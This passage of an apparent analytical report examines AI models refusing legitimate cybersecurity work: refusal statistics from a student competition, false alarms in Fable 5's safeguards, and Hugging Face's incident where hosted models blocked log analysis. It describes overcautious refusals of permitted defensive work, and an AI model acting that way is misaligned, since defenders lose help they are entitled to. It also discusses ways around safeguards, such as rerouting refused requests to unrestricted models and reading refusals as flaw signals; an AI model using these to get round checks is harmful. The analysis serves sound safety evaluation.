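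Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authorisation, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of requests that didn't mention it. When the researchers rewrote requests to remove such statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes this as rewriting the requests that the models had refused. If so, part of the fall could have occurred because the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Resubmitting the original requests unchanged would have shown how much of the fall was due to this variation.

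It is reasonable to distrust claims of authorisation, because attackers such as GTG-1002 make them too. Campbell wants developers to rely on the system around the model to signal authorisation, instead of on text in a prompt. Verified access tries to do roughly this.

The researchers' count also includes some defensible refusals. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. This was harmless inside the competition, but a model could reasonably refuse the same request from a stranger.

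The refusal count is rough. A program searched the answers for typical phrases of refusal, and three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program labelled 50% of these as refusals and the researchers labelled 35%, so Campbell and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds. But the two sets of labels agreed on 80% of the answers, so the program wrongly labelled 35 answers as refusals and missed 5 real ones. If the sample was drawn half from answers the program labelled as refusals and half from the rest, each missed refusal represents many more in the full data, where the second group is far larger, and the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out. That estimate depends on only five missed refusals, so the true rate could be well above or below 12.2%.

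The study also doesn't show how much the refusals hurt the teams. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusals with its competition score, but the paper reports no result. The harm could have ranged from a minute's delay for a student who reworded a question and got a useful answer to the loss of a server for one who gave up.

### Fable 5's false alarms

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback on any protected subject, including biology. The 5% in the earlier example is close to that figure. Anthropic's figure is not an error rate, because it includes requests that the company meant to block.

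An average over all users can hide a heavy burden on a few. If one session in 50 involved security work, Anthropic could block all of those sessions and still leave 98% of sessions unaffected. The launch figure could therefore describe a filter that security staff hardly notice or one that makes the model useless to them.

Complaints suggest that some people noticed it a lot. Antipov reported in July that ChatGPT and Claude could refuse to analyse how someone might exploit a bug even when the researcher had the owner's permission. On Anthropic's models, much of this refusal was due to policy rather than error. More accurate classifiers would help people like the ./techtipsy engineer, who was probably blocked by mistake, but they would not help these researchers.

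Coding tests give a rough idea of how much safeguards reduce a model's performance outside security. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* gives scores of 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88% for Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. If the safeguards explain the whole difference, they stopped Fable 5 from finishing about one in 24 of the tasks that Mythos 5 could finish. Some of the difference may be due to chance, and the two scores don't show whether the lost tasks were related to security.

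Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and said its safeguards would interrupt people less, which developers had wanted. According to Axios, medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users were trying to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company benefits when customers use several models, but his complaint matches the others.

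The 60% figure is less informative than it looks, because it applies to "some users" and depends on the starting point. The July classifier had already increased false alarms. If, for example, there were 100 interventions in June and 150 after the July change, a 60% cut from the July level would leave 60, a fall of only 40% since launch.

Some of the fall in interventions may also come from a rule change, since Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. Allowing requests that Anthropic used to block on purpose reduces the number of interventions without reducing false alarms.

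### Whether protection held

Axios mentions no test of whether the new safeguards stop as many attacks as the old ones. Anthropic later reported 50 blocks in 50 trials for Opus 5.5, but that is a different model, and there is no earlier figure to compare the result with.

Users can't tell from their own experience whether a classifier has improved, because a developer can cut false alarms in two ways. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 test attacks and wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless sessions. Better training might reduce the false alarms to 20 while still catching 90 attacks. Making the old classifier less sensitive could also reduce them to 20, but it might then catch only 70 attacks. Programmers would see the same drop in false alarms either way. Telling the two apart requires running the same attacks and harmless sessions against both versions and publishing both error rates. Campbell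 and colleagues make a similar recommendation for safety tests in general, which they say usually measure only whether a model helps when it shouldn't.

If a filter can't tell an attacker's well-chosen fragments from a maintainer's requests, a change that cuts the block rate for maintainers from 10% to 4% also cuts it for attackers from 10% to 4%. Fable 5.1 reduced false alarms, so it must also block a smaller share of the fragments that match harmless requests, unless Anthropic used other information, such as the account's history. Its protection against whole exploits could have stayed the same or improved.

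### Refusals during a real attack

The best-documented case of defenders losing a model's help during an incident is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which the company describes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from the attackers' agents. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code.

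Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used it to rebuild the timeline, work out which passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days.

The disclosure didn't name the models that had failed. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company identified the models there as Claude Opus and Fable and complained that their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Antipov writes that the models refused a significant part of the work, so they may have done some of it. Anthropic itself classes such work as benign, so at least some of these blocks were errors by its own standard.

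In the student competition, log analysis was the only listed task that the models never refused, possibly because of what the logs contained. Campbell found that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already happening, but that this advantage disappeared once the request included attack vocabulary. A log of a real intrusion may contain such vocabulary, since it consists largely of an attacker's commands.

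It is less clear how much harm the refusals did. *The Safety Penalty*, by David Bianco of Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't say by how long. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring had already detected the attack, so the refusals interfered only with reconstructing it. Hugging Face also had a good reason to run the analysis locally anyway, because this kept the stolen credentials and other attack data inside the company.

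Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own servers before an attack. It could follow this advice at short notice because hosting open-weight models is its business. Bianco points out that most organisations lack the equipment and expertise to do the same. He suggests cheaper arrangements, such as software that detects a refusal and automatically sends the request to a smaller unrestricted model.

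SANS reports that Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme. That should help with OpenAI's models, but the models that reportedly blocked Hugging Face's analysis were Anthropic's.

Refusals may matter more as defenders automate their work. A person can reword a refused question or do the task by hand, but Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent might fail silently, leaving a system exposed while reporting the job as complete. In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a later Cisco Talos newsletter, Bianco warns that refusals could halt an automated investigation until someone steps in, and that attackers might cause this deliberately. Neither source describes a real incident of either failure. The newsletter does report that in Talos' tests of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work, longer reasoning sometimes led to a blocked answer.

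One well-publicised incident doesn't show how often such refusals occur. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's switch of models received even more attention than its disclosure of an attack by autonomous AI, so the case may make such refusals seem more common than they are. Bianco advises security teams to measure their own refusal rates. Published results from several teams would provide the current figures that the student competition can't.

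### When a refusal gives something away

Refusals can also help the people they are meant to stop. In October 2026, *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from the security company CrowdStrike, described "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", in which defenders treat a model's refusal as a sign of a problem they can act on. Attackers could use refusals the same way.

A refusal is most informative when the filter reacts to what the model has found. If someone asks for the same review of many files and the filter blocks only one, the cause is probably something in that file or in the model's answer about it, because the wording of the request didn't change. The refusal suggests where to look for a flaw, but it doesn't reveal what the flaw is.

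For example, if 10 of 1,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a filter blocks 80% of the reviews of flawed files and 5% of the others, it would block about 58 reviews, including 8 of flawed files. Someone looking for flaws could then narrow the search from 1,000 files to those 58, and about one in seven would contain a serious flaw, compared with one in 100 before.

With fewer false alarms, a block is a stronger sign that a file is flawed. If the filter in this example wrongly blocked only 2% of the harmless files, it would block about 28 reviews, and nearly three in ten of those would concern a flawed file. A developer could hide this signal by blocking every review, but defenders would then get no reviews.

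Refusals that depend only on the wording of a request reveal much less about the code. The competition study suggests that many of the 2024 models' refusals were like this, since a program could predict them fairly well from the requests alone. Anthropic's current classifiers also check the model's answers, so their refusals may reveal more.

### The price of releasing the model

Anthropic told Axios in June that it was starting with conservative safeguards and would improve them over time. The developers argue that the false alarms are acceptable because without strict safeguards the public wouldn't have got the model at all, just as it didn't get Mythos Preview. On this view, it is unfair to compare Fable 5 with an imaginary version without filters. A programmer who is switched to a fallback model in 5% of sessions still has the stronger model for the other 95%. In a flagged session, they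 usually get Opus 4.8, which they could have used anyway.

This argument works well for most programmers, who lose some time to interruptions but otherwise get at least as much help as before the release. It is weaker for anyone whose work the older model also refuses. Hugging Face reportedly ran into blocks on both Opus and Fable, so falling back from one to the other might not have helped it.

The argument also justifies caution at launch better than it justifies any particular number of false alarms. Anthropic reduced the interventions within three months, as it had said it would. Either it had learned to block more accurately, it had decided to accept more risk, or the June safeguards had been stricter than necessary. Outsiders can't tell which without a test of both versions.

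Security specialists gained the least from the June release. On cyber tasks, Fable 5 with its fallback did about as well as Opus 4.8, and individual professionals couldn't yet get verified access to anything stronger.
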